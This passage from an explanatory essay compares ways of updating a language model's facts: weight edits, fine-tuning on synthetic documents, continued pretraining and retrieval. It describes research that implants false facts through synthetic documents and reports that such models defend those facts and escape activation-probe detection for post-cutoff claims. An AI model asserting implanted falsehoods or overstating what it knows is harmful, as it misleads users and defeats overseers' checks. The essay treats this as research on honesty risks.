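The researchers edited their model by fine-tuning a small rank-one addition to its weights, a method that other studies had found competitive with ROME. The edited model gave the new answer to the edited statement 100 per cent of the time, but it answered related questions correctly only 1 per cent of the time when the edit should have changed their answers too. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The ideal reasoner then gave politician as her most likely occupation, but the edited model still gave Hollywood producer. It also failed to identify the statement it had just been trained on as true.

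The 1 per cent figure depends on how the artificial world works. A person's job there depends only on where they studied, so the ideal reasoner gives no separate weight to all the sentences that call Coates a producer. A real reader would give them weight, and might reasonably still believe she is a producer after learning about her education. The model is also tiny, and it hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean before the edit, so its logical failures are weak evidence about larger models.

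The ideal reasoner has a further drawback for changing facts, because it treats old and new sentences as evidence about one unchanging world. That assumption makes sense when someone corrects an error about a person's education. But 300 articles from 2025 that name A as prime minister are hardly evidence against B being prime minister in November 2026. To work out who is prime minister, an ideal reasoner would have to date each sentence and allow for a change between the old articles and the new one, as the two-step Bayesian rule does.

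### Training on more text

Further training takes more computation than a rank-one edit but gives the model more to learn from. Fine-tuning on a single fact repeats a few statements about B. Continued pretraining resumes the original kind of training on a large amount of new text, such as a year of news, which normally covers the election, the new ministers and A's departure as well as B's name. Developers can imitate this for a particular fact by having another model write thousands of documents in which the fact is true, then training on them.

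Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold facts learned from such synthetic documents. They used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, a model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts, and the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag marking the synthetic texts, the trained model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared this training with persuasive system prompts and with AlphaEdit, a recent relative of ROME.

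One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. To test whether a model relied on it, Slocum and colleagues asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents and prompted models both used the false temperature, but models edited with AlphaEdit seldom did. A model that had learned about B by training on documents would probably get the cabinet question right.

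The models trained on documents also defended most of the facts. They usually kept them when told that their training had included something false, and they often tried to persuade the other model in debates. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The prompted models gave the facts up much more often, which Slocum and colleagues count as a sign of shallow belief. But the facts were false, so giving them up under scrutiny was the right response.

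The same firmness makes the method risky for honesty. The researchers trained classifiers on a smaller model's internal activations to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods, but none of those about events after the cutoff. If a developer trained a model on documents about an appointment that never happened, the model could sincerely assert it, and neither the user nor a check of this kind would detect the error. Training documents would also need to date their claims, because once B leaves office, a firm but undated belief about B might be harder to correct than the old belief about A.

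This experiment also doesn't show that the method preserves history, because its facts from after the cutoff were new events, with no earlier answer in the training data for the model to keep. In principle, documents could describe both A's term and B's and say when one followed the other, but someone would have to test this by repeating Yin and colleagues' questions about the past.

Teaching a model a few later facts also makes it harder for the model to describe the limits of its knowledge accurately. On open questions about events after the cutoff, the trained models declined to answer about 20 per cent of the time because the event was too recent, down from about 50 per cent for the original model. The rest of the time they answered, although they had learned nothing else about the period. If the developer moved the stated cutoff to March 2026 because of one appointment, the model might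 wrongly assume that its training covered everything else that happened that spring. Continued pretraining on varied new text avoids this problem better because it updates the model's knowledge of many subjects together.

### Retrieval or new weights?

Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model dated documents when it needs them. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared retrieval with editing and further training at a realistic scale. They collected 506,035 questions from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024 and applied the changes in order to five small open models. ROME and MEMIT ruined the model they edited within a few hundred changes. A method designed for long sequences of edits did no lasting damage, but after 10,000 changes the model had returned to roughly its original accuracy.

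Further training did better. Thede and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones. This worked for roughly the first 100,000 changes, but then the model began to forget. When they blended each new set of added weights with the earlier sets, the model kept learning facts to the end and forgot little. However, many of the changes added facts about the past, such as the doctoral adviser of the medieval poet and mathematician Omar Khayyám, so the results are better evidence about learning new facts than about replacing old ones.

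Retrieval was the most accurate method by a wide margin, and at most doubled the time needed to answer. The test favoured it, because its store held the same questions and answers that the models had to learn. When the questions were reworded, it still got 79 per cent right. It did badly on questions that required two facts, such as which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. Such questions don't name the link between the facts (here, the iPod), and the system searched only once per question, so it found both facts only 10 per cent of the time. A model that can read one result and search again should do better.

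According to Hase and colleagues, Pinter and Elhadad conclude from such weaknesses that developers shouldn't treat models as editable stores of facts. They prefer updating the documents that a model retrieves. Honesty is another reason to prefer this approach. Developers can keep a dated document about A's term when they add one about B. The user can see the source and judge how much to trust it, and the developer can delete the report about B if it turns out to be false.

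Hase and colleagues reply that models in many settings need to learn new facts over time, and that developers need control over individual beliefs, for instance to remove sensitive information. Pinter and Elhadad themselves accept that retrieved text may conflict with what the model learned in training. For changing facts, the best reason to update the weights is that a model consults documents only when something prompts it to. Llama 3.1 gave an outdated limit for lead in workers' blood when the question didn't hint that the limit had changed. Newer weights would have helped there even without a search. They also help a model plan its searches, since a model whose weights reflect a March election will look for the new cabinet.

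This argument supports regular training on broad, dated text, but it gives little support to single-fact edits. When only the prime minister has changed, a dated notice in the prompt gives the model the same information with less risk of damaging what it learned about A. A developer who edits the weights anyway should test more than the new name before release. The tests should also cover who held office in June 2025, who leads the cabinet now, and whether "B is prime minister" is true.
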